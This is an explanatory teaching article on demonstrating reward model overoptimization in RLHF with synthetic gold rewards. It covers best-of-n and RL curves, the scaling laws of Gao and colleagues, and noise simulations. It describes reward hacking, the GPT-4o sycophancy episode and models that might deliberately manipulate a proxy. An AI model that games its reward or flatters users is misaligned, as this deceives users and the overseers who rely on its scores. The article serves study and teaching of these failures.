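# Demonstrating reward model overoptimization in coursework with synthetic gold rewards

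## What the exercise shows and the ideas it uses

Reward model overoptimization is a failure that can occur when developers tune a language model to score well on a learned measure of quality. The model's answers improve at first, but past some point they get worse while the score keeps rising. Learned scores are a standard part of turning a raw language model into an assistant. People compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and the developers then train the assistant to give answers that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

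A class can show overoptimization on one plot. The horizontal axis records how hard the students have pushed the language model towards the learned score. The proxy reward, which is that learned score, climbs all the way across. The gold reward, which the experiment treats as the truth, rises with the proxy at first, flattens, and then falls. Overoptimization is the region to the right of the gold line's peak, where more proxy reward goes with less gold reward. The vertical distance between the lines is the proxy–gold gap. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) contains the best-known plot of this kind, and a class exercise is in effect an attempt to reproduce it with far less computing power.

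Outside an experiment, developers can usually see only the rising proxy score. Nathan Lambert opens *Lecture 9* of his 2026 course on post-training with an example. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI shipped an update to GPT-4o that made the model validate nearly anything a user told it, and the company rolled it back three days later. By Lambert's account of the postmortem, a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks had overpowered the primary rewards. Offline benchmarks looked good and A/B testers preferred the new version. Expert testers reported that the model felt off, but no deployment evaluation tracked sycophancy, so there was no falling score to confirm the problem.

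### From comparisons to a reward model

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Nobody knows how to write a formula for a good answer, so developers fit the model to comparisons between responses. Lambert's *Lecture 2*, from the same course, gives an example in which the prompt asks for one sentence on why the sky is blue. One response explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The other trails off into "basically just physics". An annotator picks the better response without having to score either.

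The Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 method for analysing paired comparisons, turns such choices into scores. It gives every item a positive strength p and sets the probability that item i beats item j at p_i / (p_i + p_j). Neural networks produce numbers of either sign, so one writes each strength as the exponential of a score s. Dividing top and bottom by the exponential of the winner's score then leaves a function of the difference alone:

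P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(s_chosen − s_rejected), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training looks for the parameters that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Taking the logarithm and flipping the sign gives the quantity to minimise for each pair, the logistic loss:

loss = −log σ(s_chosen − s_rejected)

Suppose the reward model scores the scattering answer at 1.2 and the vague one at 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the model's predicted probability for the annotator's choice is σ(0.8) = 0.69, and the loss is 0.37. If the scores were reversed, the probability would be 0.31, the loss would be 1.17, and the correction to the parameters would be a little over twice as strong. A model that scores both answers equally has a loss of log 2, or 0.69, so a proxy whose average loss on held-out data stays at that level has probably learned nothing useful.

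Adding 10 to both scores doesn't change the calculation, so a reward model's zero point is arbitrary, and two reward models need a common scale before their scores can be plotted on the same axis. Gao and colleagues shift each model's scores so that responses from the untouched language model average zero, and they also adjust the units. A class that skips this step can find a large gap between proxy and gold scores that comes only from the mismatched scales.

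Building a reward model takes little code. The usual recipe, which Lambert sets out, is to add a linear layer with one output to an existing language model, read the score at the last token of the response, and train for one pass over the comparisons to avoid overfitting. In the exercise, the gold reward replaces the annotator and determines the winner of each training pair. The model trained on these pairs is the proxy reward model.

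### Two ways to push, and a measure of how far

The policy is the language model that writes the responses. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where it means whatever chooses the actions. For any prompt, the policy assigns a probability to every possible response. The reference policy is the model before optimization begins, usually one already trained to some extent to follow instructions.

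Best-of-n sampling is the simplest way to use a reward model. One draws n responses to a prompt from the reference policy, scores them all with the proxy, and keeps the highest. No parameters change. Imagine that four responses come out in this order:

| Response | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 0.4 |

With n = 1 the student keeps a response with a gold reward of 0.2, with n = 2 one with 1.0, and with n = 3 one with 1.1. At n = 4 the last response has the highest proxy score, and the gold reward drops to 0.4. The drop happens because a larger n makes it more likely that the sample includes a response the proxy overrates. These numbers are invented, and with real prompts the curve appears only in the average over many of them.

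Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy generates responses, the proxy scores them, and an algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. Over many steps, the policy can come to produce responses that the reference policy would almost never have generated, and that best-of-n is therefore unlikely to find. Developers usually limit this drift with a penalty, training the policy to maximise the average proxy reward minus β times its KL distance from the reference policy. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference.

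KL distance (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the optimized policy has moved from the reference policy. It is the average, over responses sampled from the optimized policy, of each response's log-probability under that policy minus its log-probability under the reference policy. Zero means that the two policies behave identically. Suppose there are only two possible replies, and the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5 while the optimized policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The KL distance is then 0.37 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. If the two policies switch roles, it is 0.51. For this sort of reason, Lambert's textbook, the RLHF Book, notes that "distance" is a colloquial term here, because the quantity doesn't meet the formal requirements for one. Plots often use its square root, written d, because the divergence behaves like a squared distance. For best-of-n,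 a short formula gives the KL distance from n, but for reinforcement learning students have to estimate it from sampled log-probabilities. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL distance than best-of-n for a similar effect, so KL distance is useful for comparing settings of one method but a poor guide for comparing the two methods.

Goodhart's law holds that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains how this happens with reward models. Early in optimization, a high proxy reward goes with real quality. Strong optimization then moves the policy towards kinds of response that were rare in the proxy's training data, where the score comes to depend on surface features that used to accompany quality, such as length or a confident tone.

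### Why overoptimization is not overfitting

Lambert distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting, though a student who watches the gold line fall will probably call it overfitting. An overfitted model has memorized its training examples, so its accuracy on the same task rises for those examples and drops for held-out ones. Under overoptimization, the policy does get better at the proxy objective, on validation prompts as well as training prompts, but the proxy objective has diverged from the true one.

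Held-out accuracy, the usual check on a reward model, does not detect overoptimization. Suppose the proxy picks the same winner as the gold reward in 75 per cent of held-out comparisons. Best-of-n does not change the proxy's parameters, so its accuracy on those comparisons is the same at n = 1 and n = 1,024. But the comparisons use ordinary pairs of responses from the reference policy, while best-of-n at n = 1,024 keeps only the response with the highest proxy score, which is much more likely to be overrated than a response in an ordinary pair. Proxy reward also rises on fresh prompts, so only the gold reward curve reveals the problem.

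Lambert's slide also calls overoptimization a measurement problem, not a generalization problem. That is a bit too simple for a class exercise. The proxy learns from comparisons labeled by the gold reward, so with enough capacity and enough varied comparisons it should rank responses much as the gold reward does. Much of the gap that students see is therefore a failure of the proxy, not the policy, to generalize. This is compatible with Lambert's list of causes, taken from the researcher John Schulman, which includes reward models that cannot fit the preferences and reward models that overfit their training set, as well as policies trained too hard. RLHF with real people has a further problem that the exercise rules out by design, which is that the annotators' choices may themselves miss what users want, and collecting more choices of the same kind would not help.

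An experiment at Anthropic looked for overoptimization without using a gold reward. The researchers split human preference data in half, trained a 52-billion-parameter reward model on each half, optimized a policy against one of them, and scored it with both. According to the RLHF Book, gains on the first model stopped carrying over to the second after roughly 150,000 training samples. This method catches errors peculiar to one half of the data but misses errors common to both. If all the annotators had liked long answers, for example, both models would have learned to reward them and their scores would have stayed together.

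### What a synthetic gold reward buys

Human raters are the obvious way to check the falling line, but they are expensive. Gao and colleagues explain that a curve needs many labels because each preference probability takes many judgements to estimate, the effects are small, and the measurement has to be repeated at every point along the axis. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports paying crowdworkers a median of $21 an hour, with costs of $3,000 for comparisons on 10,000 instructions and another $242 each time one model was evaluated on 805 instructions. A sweep that doubles n from 1 to 1,024 has eleven points, so human evaluation at that rate would cost about $2,700, on top of the $3,000 for training data. A student who found a bug would have to pay for the evaluation again. Crowdwork is also at the cheap end of the market. The RLHF Book describes a commercial contract of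 around $500,000, delivered over six weeks, as a smaller one.

Treating another score as the truth removes most of this cost. Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold reward and trained proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on comparisons it labelled. A gold reward model can score every response at every n, and it gives the same response the same score every time a student reruns the code. If the proxy and gold scores diverge, annotator error can't be the explanation, because the gold reward is correct by definition. This works only if the gold reward is used solely to label the training comparisons and judge the final outputs. If it also influences the selection step, even indirectly through a student tuning the proxy to improve the gold scores, the experiment no longer measures overoptimization as intended.

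Using a gold reward model makes the exercise less realistic. A falling gold line means that responses got worse by the gold model's standard, which may differ from a human reader's. Lambert notes that a proxy trained on gold labels adds another layer of approximation, and that real models diverge in a slightly different way. A chapter summary from the publisher Manning gives a rule of thumb for preference data in general, that human labels have high noise and low bias while synthetic labels have low noise and high bias. This is mostly an advantage for teaching, because a steady bias in the gold reward doesn't harm a demonstration that treats that reward as true, although the lack of noise can change the shape of the curve.

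The gold reward can come from an exact rule that a program computes, from a larger reward model, or from simulated annotators, which are language models prompted to choose the better of two responses. Cost rises roughly in that order, and the cheapest versions may not need a graphics card. Lynx Cortex's online course notes describe a planned reward-model lab that would run on ordinary processors, with 160 training pairs and 40 held out. The expected result is a sharp curve that turns at low n, but this is only a forecast, and 40 pairs are enough to estimate the proxy's accuracy only to within about 14 percentage points either way. In the table, the times for the exact rule and the larger reward model are planning estimates for a small class project. The prices and training times for simulated annotators come from Dubois and colleagues (2023).

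| Source of the gold reward | Hardware and time | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rule that a program computes | Laptop processor for toy policies and small proxies; minutes to about an hour | The turning point with no error in the gold reward itself, and the exact feature that the proxy got wrong; little about open-ended answers |
| Larger reward model | One graphics card with about 24 GB of memory (a gold model of 6 billion parameters takes some 12 GB at 16-bit precision); an afternoon to a day, mostly generating and scoring responses | The design closest to the 2022 experiment, including the effect of proxy size and of the number of comparisons; the gold model has quirks of its own |
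| Simulated annotators | About $6 per 1,000 training labels and $12 per 1,000 evaluation judgements; under two hours of training for most methods on eight A100 cards, with best-of-n generation among the largest computing costs | Whether label noise changes the curve, and how results compare with human judgements; the gold line is a win rate against a fixed opponent, not a score for each response |

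## The published curves that students try to reproduce

Gao and colleagues copied the training setup of InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model that follows instructions. The prompts were instructions for a broad range of language tasks. In most experiments, the policy was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, first trained for two passes on human-written demonstrations. The 6-billion-parameter gold model came from the InstructGPT project, and the proxies also used the GPT-3 architecture. The researchers left out two proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters, which did little better than chance.

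The policy generated pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the researchers always labeled the response with the higher gold reward as preferred, however small the difference. They collected 100,000 comparisons this way and held out a tenth to measure the proxies' loss. They also tried sampling the labels at random, but the results were noisier.

Labels of this kind leave out the size of the gap between two gold rewards. A pair with gold rewards of 1.01 and 1.00 gets the same label as a pair with 3 and 0, so the labels give the proxy no information about the gold model's confidence, and the size of the proxy's scores means little. The researchers corrected for this after the experiments. They shifted the scores to a common zero and divided the gold rewards by their standard deviation. They then multiplied each proxy's scores by a constant chosen to bring its implied win probabilities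 on held-out pairs as close as possible to the gold model's. These changes preserve the order of the scores, so best-of-n still keeps the same response. The researchers later decided that dividing by the standard deviation had been unnecessary, but it is useful in a class because a gain of 1 then means one standard deviation of gold reward.

Researchers still use the design. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold model with proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) applied the design to proxies that write out a verdict instead of giving a score.

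### The two fitted curves

Gao and colleagues describe the gold line with one short formula for each way of optimizing. Both use d, the square root of the KL distance. For best-of-n the formula is

R(d) = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning it is

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the mean gold reward, with the reference policy at zero, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. In the best-of-n formula, α is the slope at d = 0, and β controls how fast the slope shrinks. In the reinforcement learning formula, log d is zero at d = 1, so α is the gold reward at a KL distance of 1 nat. Because the constants have different meanings in the two formulas, their α values aren't comparable.

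The evidence is stronger for the best-of-n formula than for the reinforcement learning formula. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, a KL distance of about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new part of the curve well. They chose the reinforcement learning formula after seeing all the data, as the 2023 conference version points out. They could test it only by fitting the constants to the early part of each curve and extrapolating.

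The reinforcement learning formula also has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it is probably wrong for very small distances. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) makes the slope finite, but the extrapolations were substantially worse. Replacing the logarithm with a power of d adds a third constant, and the best fits had small exponents, for which a power law behaves much like a logarithm. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later fitted the same formula to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

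Neither formula fit the proxy line well. Under best-of-n, the line looks almost straight when plotted against d, but it bends slightly, and a straight-line fit did poorly. Students should fit the gold line and plot the proxy line without fitting it.

Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trying alternatives, not by deriving them from a theory. They think most of β comes from responses unlike the proxy's training data, where the proxy's scores stop tracking the gold reward. They link α to ordinary noise in the proxy (regressional Goodhart), which slows the gold line's rise but cannot by itself turn it downwards. When a reader on the forum LessWrong doubted that the effects separate so neatly, one of the researchers agreed that the boundary is a bit blurry outside the simplest kind of noise.

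Later theoretical work gives an upper bound on α. In *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, Mroueh (2024) proved that if the reference policy's rewards have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, no policy can gain more than σ√2 × d in average reward. With gold rewards scaled to a standard deviation of 1, this bound is a straight line with a slope of about 1.41. If a student's fitted α is 3, either the gold rewards have very heavy tails or, more likely, there is a mistake in the units.

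### Where the curves turn

The best-of-n formula multiplies out to αd − βd². Its derivative is α − 2βd, which is zero at

d = α/2β

Putting this back into the formula gives α²/2β − α²/4β, so the height of the peak is

R = α²/4β

The curve is a parabola in d. The gold reward returns to the reference policy's level at d = α/β, where d is twice its value at the peak and the KL distance is four times its value there. Real data aren't guaranteed to show a single peak, but *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives conditions under which the true reward has at most one turning point.

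For reinforcement learning, the derivative of d(α − β log d) is α − β log d − β. Setting it to zero gives log d = α/β − 1, so the peak is at

d = exp(α/β − 1)

At that point the bracket α − β log d equals β, and the height is

R = βd

Because the ratio α/β is in an exponent, a small change in β moves this peak a long way. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is at a KL distance of 7.4 nats, with a height of 1.36. Lowering β to 0.4 moves the peak to 20 nats and raises its height to 1.79.

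Students who check their algebra against the paper may find an error in the caption of an appendix figure. The figure plots the predicted maximum gold reward under best-of-n, but the caption gives the formula as α/2β, which is the position of the peak. The height of the peak is α²/4β. Doubling every gold reward doubles both α and β, which leaves α/2β unchanged, although the maximum reward must double. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the caption's formula gives 2 and the correct one gives 1. The conference version has the same caption. The plotted values may still be correct.

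### How large n has to be

A class needs to know whether its sweep will reach the peak at all. For best-of-n the KL distance is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a post on the mathematics of best-of-n, gives the intuition for the KL formula. Keeping the best of n responses is roughly like sampling from the top 1/n of the distribution, which would give a KL distance of log n. The exact value is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is nearly one nat lower when n is large. Mroueh shows that this formula is exact when the proxy's scores vary continuously and no two responses share a score, and that it is an upper bound under weaker assumptions.

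Suppose a class has a proxy with α = 1 and β = 0.25, values chosen for convenience and not taken from published work. The peak is at d = 2, a KL distance of 4. Solving log n − (n − 1)/n = 4 gives n ≈ 147, a manageable number of samples per prompt. If a better proxy halves β to 0.125, the peak moves to d = 4, a KL distance of 16, and reaching it takes about 24 million samples per prompt, roughly 160,000 times as many.

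| n | KL distance (nats) | d | Gold reward, β = 0.25 | Gold reward, β = 0.125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 | 1.13 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 0.99 | 1.38 |
| 256 | 4.55 | 2.13 | 1.00 | 1.56 |
| 1,024 | 5.93 | 2.44 | 0.95 | 1.69 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 | 1.91 |

The values in the β = 0.125 column are still rising at n = 60,000. A student with this proxy would see both the proxy and gold rewards rise, and might conclude without good reason that overoptimization does not happen or that the code has a bug.

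In the column for β = 0.25, the gold reward barely moves between n = 64 and n = 256, and at n = 1,024 it is only 0.05 below its peak. Near the top, the loss is β times the squared distance from the peak, so a sweep that goes just past the peak shows a plateau. To see a clear fall, the class needs either a much larger n or a proxy for which the gold reward peaks earlier. Under these constants, the gold reward would not return to the reference policy's level until d = 4, which again takes 24 million samples per prompt.

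The n at the peak is about exp(1 + α²/4β²). *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) derives a similar expression for problems with definite right answers, an exponential in the squared gap between the mean scores of correct and wrong answers. Extra sampling is therefore a poor remedy for a missing peak, and weakening the proxy takes far less compute. A sweep to n = 1,024 reaches d = 2.44 and contains the peak only if α is less than about 4.9 times β. Going to 60,000 takes nearly 59 times as many samples and raises that limit only to about 6.3.

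### What makes a proxy turn early

Overoptimization depends partly on the proxy's size. Gao and colleagues held the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and the training data at 90,000 comparisons. Under best-of-n, they found that α and β changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. Under reinforcement learning, a single α worked for every size and only β changed. In both cases, β fell as the proxy grew. Lambert also reads the plots as showing that with larger proxies, the gold reward peaks later and declines more gently.

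More training data also helps, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size stayed close to chance, and optimizing against them produced little gold reward. Averaged over sizes, the validation loss was 0.686 after 2,000 comparisons and 0.655 after 8,000, compared with 0.693 for guessing. Running four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons lowered the loss only to 0.684 and did not change the gold reward. A class that is short of data would do better to label new pairs than to train for longer.

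Larger proxies did not need much less data than small ones to get past this floor. "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" notes that this contradicted other internal findings and might be an artefact of the setup. The figure of 2,000 also comes from GPT-3 models learning a broad notion of a good answer. A proxy that has to learn one simple rule may need far less data, and the lab in the Lynx Cortex notes, which uses 160 training pairs, depends on this.

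Above the floor, more data gave higher gold rewards and less overoptimization, but α and β varied less regularly with the amount of data than with proxy size. Aouad and colleagues have since proposed a law for the effect of data, in which the peak gold reward grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Gao and colleagues also suspected that two proxies with the same validation loss would be equally robust to optimization, regardless of their size and amount of training data, though they call their evidence for this weak. If this holds, a class could use validation loss to choose a proxy before running a sweep.

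Policy size had little effect on when overoptimization began. The researchers compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, using a 12-million-parameter proxy, and saw similar results with a 3-billion-parameter proxy. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimization. The gold reward peaked at almost the same KL distance for both policies, and the proxy–gold gap was almost the same too, so the more capable policy did not seem to find the proxy's weak spots sooner. The comparison covers only two sizes, and the researchers describe it as a brief exploration, but it is encouraging for a class that can only run a small policy.

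### Reinforcement learning and the KL penalty

Lambert puts the KL distance in the reinforcement learning plots at about ten times that in the best-of-n plots. Best-of-n searches close to the reference policy, and its KL distance grows only with log n. In reinforcement learning, each update starts from the policy that the last update produced, and without a penalty the KL distance grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of that growth may be unrelated to reward, because a policy can increase its KL distance by changing its wording in ways that affect neither the proxy score nor the gold score.

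The curves for best-of-n and reinforcement learning are much closer together when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward instead of KL distance. Early on, reinforcement learning still needs a larger rise in proxy reward to reach the same gold reward as best-of-n, but it then peaks at a higher gold reward. A class that runs both methods should probably make both plots.

Almost all of the reinforcement learning runs used no KL penalty. When the researchers varied the penalty, using a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each, the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved. A stronger penalty made training settle at a shorter distance, with the same gold reward as an unpenalised run at that distance, so its effect on the gold reward was like that of stopping early. The penalty also raised the proxy reward at a given distance, which widened the proxy–gold gap.

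This result surprised at least one reader on LessWrong, who had expected the penalty to do something that early stopping could not. Lecturers should not present it as a general fact about KL penalties because, according to the paper, it could be particularly sensitive to the training settings, which were mostly PPO defaults. PPO also limits how far each update can move the policy from a recent version, so even the runs without an explicit penalty were constrained to some degree.

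The reinforcement learning formula leads to one more prediction, about collecting new labels and retraining the proxy during training. Suppose that training covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a fresh proxy for each stage and the same α and β throughout. Each stage contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the k stages add up to

d(α − β log d + β log k)

The gain over a single proxy is βd log k. The derivation assumes that distances in d add up from stage to stage, and it must fail for large k because the formula breaks down at short distances. The researchers did not test it.

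### One riddle and many prompts

The smooth curves are averages over many prompts. For a single prompt, the gold reward can fluctuate. The paper's appendix shows one question, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", across a sweep with the 1.2-billion-parameter policy and a 12-million-parameter proxy.

| n | Response with the highest proxy reward | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
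| 1 | A confused passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 3 | A pipe that has trouble staying full | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 and 10,000 | A bore hole in rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy reward never falls, because a larger sample can only replace the winner with an answer that scores higher. The gold reward rises until the correct answer wins at n = 10, drops below zero when the tornado answer wins, and then recovers. A student who tried only this riddle and stopped at n = 1,000 would see clear overoptimization, but one who continued to 30,000 would find the highest gold reward at the end and might report the opposite.

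Averaging removes this noise slowly. If gold rewards have a standard deviation of about 1, the mean over 100 prompts has a standard error of about 0.1, twice the drop from the peak to n = 1,024 in the earlier example. Using the same prompts at every n helps because differences between prompts then largely cancel. Gao and colleagues also used an estimator that reuses one pool of samples for every n.

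The riddle also shows that the gold model's rewards can differ from human judgment. The gold model gave the pothole a higher reward than the sponge, and hardly any human reader would agree. The pothole still counts as the better answer in the experiment, because the gold reward defines quality there.

The paper lists this kind of mismatch, between the labels and what people actually want, as its main limitation. The conference version adds that the method gives only a lower bound on overoptimization, and that the underestimate probably gets worse as the proxy approaches the gold model in size. A likely reason is that similar models make similar mistakes, and a mistake they share doesn't show up as a gap between their scores. This is another reason for a class to use a proxy much smaller than the gold model.

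All the published fits come from the InstructGPT setting, although the researchers saw visually similar results in WebGPT, a system that answers questions by browsing the web. They did not expect that their models could deliberately manipulate a proxy, and they caution that the fitted laws may break down for models that can.

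## Exercises in which the true reward is known exactly

A gold reward model has quirks, as the pothole answer shows, and it needs a graphics card. A class can start more simply, with a number in a table, a formula or an answer key as the gold reward. The smallest of these exercises need no language model, and students can work out by hand why the gold reward rises and then falls.

### Three responses on paper

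Suppose that a policy can give only three responses to a prompt.

| Response | Probability under the reference policy | Gold reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The proxy correctly ranks A above B, but its highest score goes to C, the worst response and the rarest. Best-of-n returns B only if all n draws are B, which happens with probability 0.49^n. It avoids C only if no draw is C, which happens with probability 0.98^n. So the chances of each response winning are

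P(B) = 0.49^n, P(A) = 0.98^n − 0.49^n, P(C) = 1 − 0.98^n

At n = 4 these come to 0.0576 for B, 0.8647 for A and 0.0776 for C. The mean gold reward is then 0.0576 × 0.6 + 0.8647 × 0.9 + 0.0776 × 0.4 = 0.844. Doing the same sum with n left as a letter gives both lines of the plot:

mean gold reward = 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.98^n − 0.3 × 0.49^n

mean proxy reward = 0.64 − 0.02 × 0.98^n − 0.14 × 0.49^n

| n | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) | Mean gold reward | Mean proxy reward |
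|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.490 | 0.490 | 0.020 | 0.743 | 0.552 |
| 4 | 0.865 | 0.058 | 0.078 | 0.844 | 0.613 |
| 16 | 0.724 | 0.000 | 0.276 | 0.762 | 0.626 |
| 64 | 0.274 | 0.000 | 0.726 | 0.537 | 0.635 |
| 256 | 0.006 | 0.000 | 0.994 | 0.403 | 0.640 |

The proxy formula subtracts two terms that both shrink as n grows, so the proxy reward always rises. The gold formula subtracts one shrinking term and adds another. The subtracted term, which represents B dropping out, roughly halves with each extra draw, so most of its benefit comes in the first few draws. The added term, which represents C taking over from A, shrinks by only 2 per cent per draw. The gold reward peaks at n = 4, and from n = 19 it is lower than the average for a single response chosen at random.

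By the usual test, this is a good proxy: when two draws from the reference policy differ, it picks the better one about 92 per cent of the time, because nearly all such pairs are A against B. Students can also change C's proxy reward and redo the table. Lowering it from 0.64 to 0.60 gives A the highest proxy reward, and the gold reward then rises towards 0.9 as n increases, without ever falling. Raising it to 64 leaves the gold rewards unchanged, since best-of-n uses only the order of the scores.

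When plotting the table against KL distance, it is more accurate to compute the distance directly from the probabilities than to use the usual formula in n. With so few possible responses, the draws often tie, which makes the formula only an upper bound. At n = 256 it gives 4.55 nats, while the exact value is 3.86.

### Why ordinary noise does not bend the curve

Students can next simulate a proxy reward that equals the gold reward plus random noise. If the noise is normal and independent of the gold reward, overoptimization will never appear, however large n becomes. Students should prove this before they look for a bug.

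Let X be the gold reward of a random response, normally distributed with mean 0 and variance σ². Let Z be independent normal noise with mean 0 and variance τ², and let the proxy reward be P = X + Z. Write k for the share of the proxy's variance that comes from the gold reward:

k = σ² / (σ² + τ²)

The covariance of X with P is σ², and the variance of P is σ² + τ². The covariance of X − kP with P is therefore σ² − k(σ² + τ²), which is zero. Jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent, so X − kP averages zero whatever the value of P, and

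E[X | P = p] = kp

Best-of-n chooses its winner by P alone, so the winner's expected gold reward is k times its expected proxy reward. The expected proxy reward never falls as n grows. With equal variances, k is one half. The proxy reward then averages 2.50 and the gold reward 1.25 at n = 16, and they average 4.58 and 2.29 at n = 1,000. The gap between them widens as n grows, but the expected gold reward never starts to fall.

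This is regressional Goodhart, in which part of the selection pressure favors lucky noise. Gao and colleagues prove the identity in an appendix, along with an approximate version for small bounded noise.

The gold reward doesn't have to be normal for this to hold. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that with normal noise the expected gold reward rises with the proxy score for any distribution of gold rewards. Given a score p, the weight on a gold reward of x is its original probability times exp(−(p − x)²/2τ²). When the square is expanded, the only factor that involves both p and x is exp(px/τ²), so a higher p always moves weight towards higher x. The paper also shows that the expected gold reward always rises with the score if the noise density is log-concave, meaning that its logarithm never curves upwards. For any other independent noise, there is some two-valued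 gold reward whose expected value falls over part of the range of scores.

### Errors that do bend it

Switching the simulation's errors from a normal distribution to Student's t distribution takes only a one-line change. The t distribution looks much like a normal curve in the middle, but its tails shrink as a power of the distance from the centre, so very large errors are far more common. The effect is easiest to see when half the responses are right (gold reward 1) and half are wrong (gold reward 0). A score of 10 then means either a right response with an error of 9 or a wrong one with an error of 10. Under standard normal noise, an error of 9 is about 13,000 times as likely as an error of 10, so the response is almost certainly right. Under a t distribution with three degrees of freedom, an error of 9 is only 1.5 times as likely.

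| Proxy reward | Chance that the response is right, normal noise | Chance that it is right, t noise with three degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| 10 | over 0.999 | 0.60 |
| 100 | over 0.999 | 0.51 |

When errors have heavy tails, an extreme score mostly indicates an extreme error. The mean gold reward under best-of-n rises from 0.5 to about 0.73 at n = 11, then drops to about 0.66 at n = 100 and 0.58 at n = 1,000. Gui and colleagues calculated that the peak in this set-up falls at n = 5 for one degree of freedom, 11 for three, and 22 to 24 for five. The scale of the noise mainly affects the height of the peak.

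An instructor should choose the noise's degrees of freedom carefully, because they affect whether students see the gold reward fall. In simulations with a uniformly distributed gold reward and n up to 512, the same researchers found that the gold reward fell clearly at every noise level they tried when the noise had between 2.5 and 6 degrees of freedom. With 30 degrees of freedom, it was still rising at n = 512, although in theory it must eventually fall. A more accurate proxy also delays the fall. At 2.5 degrees of freedom, raising the correlation between proxy and gold rewards from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from n = 12 to n = 32 and made the drop smaller. With Laplace noise, whose tails shrink exponentially, the gold reward levels off instead of falling.

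Heavy tails have a more drastic consequence for training with a KL penalty. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that if errors make the proxy reward heavy-tailed while the gold reward is not, some policies have arbitrarily high proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy, but no better gold reward. Suppose the reference policy produces scores above t with probability 1/t³. A policy that produces them with probability 10/t instead gains at least about 10 in mean proxy reward. Its KL divergence is roughly (10/t) × log(10t²), which is 0.16 nats at t = 1,000 and 0.0003 nats at t = 1,000,000. The divergence is small because the policy behaves normally nearly all the time.

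Best-of-n, by contrast, can reach higher scores only by increasing n. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that the expected reward of best-of-n grows no faster than a power of log n for a broad class of tails, and concludes that best-of-n avoids the severe form of the problem. The t distribution's tails are too heavy for that class, so the result does not cover the classroom simulation.

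To investigate whether real reward models make heavy-tailed errors, Kwa and colleagues looked at the scores that two open reward models gave to tens of thousands of sequences, and also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The evidence mostly pointed to light tails, although one plot was ambiguous. A light-tailed score doesn't strictly prove a light-tailed error, but it makes heavy tails an unlikely explanation for the published curves. Their reassuring theorem for light tails assumes that the error is independent of the gold reward, and they think real reward models probably violate that assumption.

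Even when all the noise is normal, the true reward can rise and then fall as n grows if the noise is not independent of the true reward. Suppose that right and wrong responses are equally common, and that right ones have scores with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, while wrong ones have mean 0 and standard deviation 2. About 69 per cent of responses that score 1 are then right, but only 14 per cent of those that score 4. Wrong responses score lower on average, but their scores vary more, so they make up most of the highest scores in a large sample. In simulations of this kind, Gui and colleagues found that best-of-n eventually did worse than picking at random, and that one failing proxy still ranked 83 per cent of pairs correctly.

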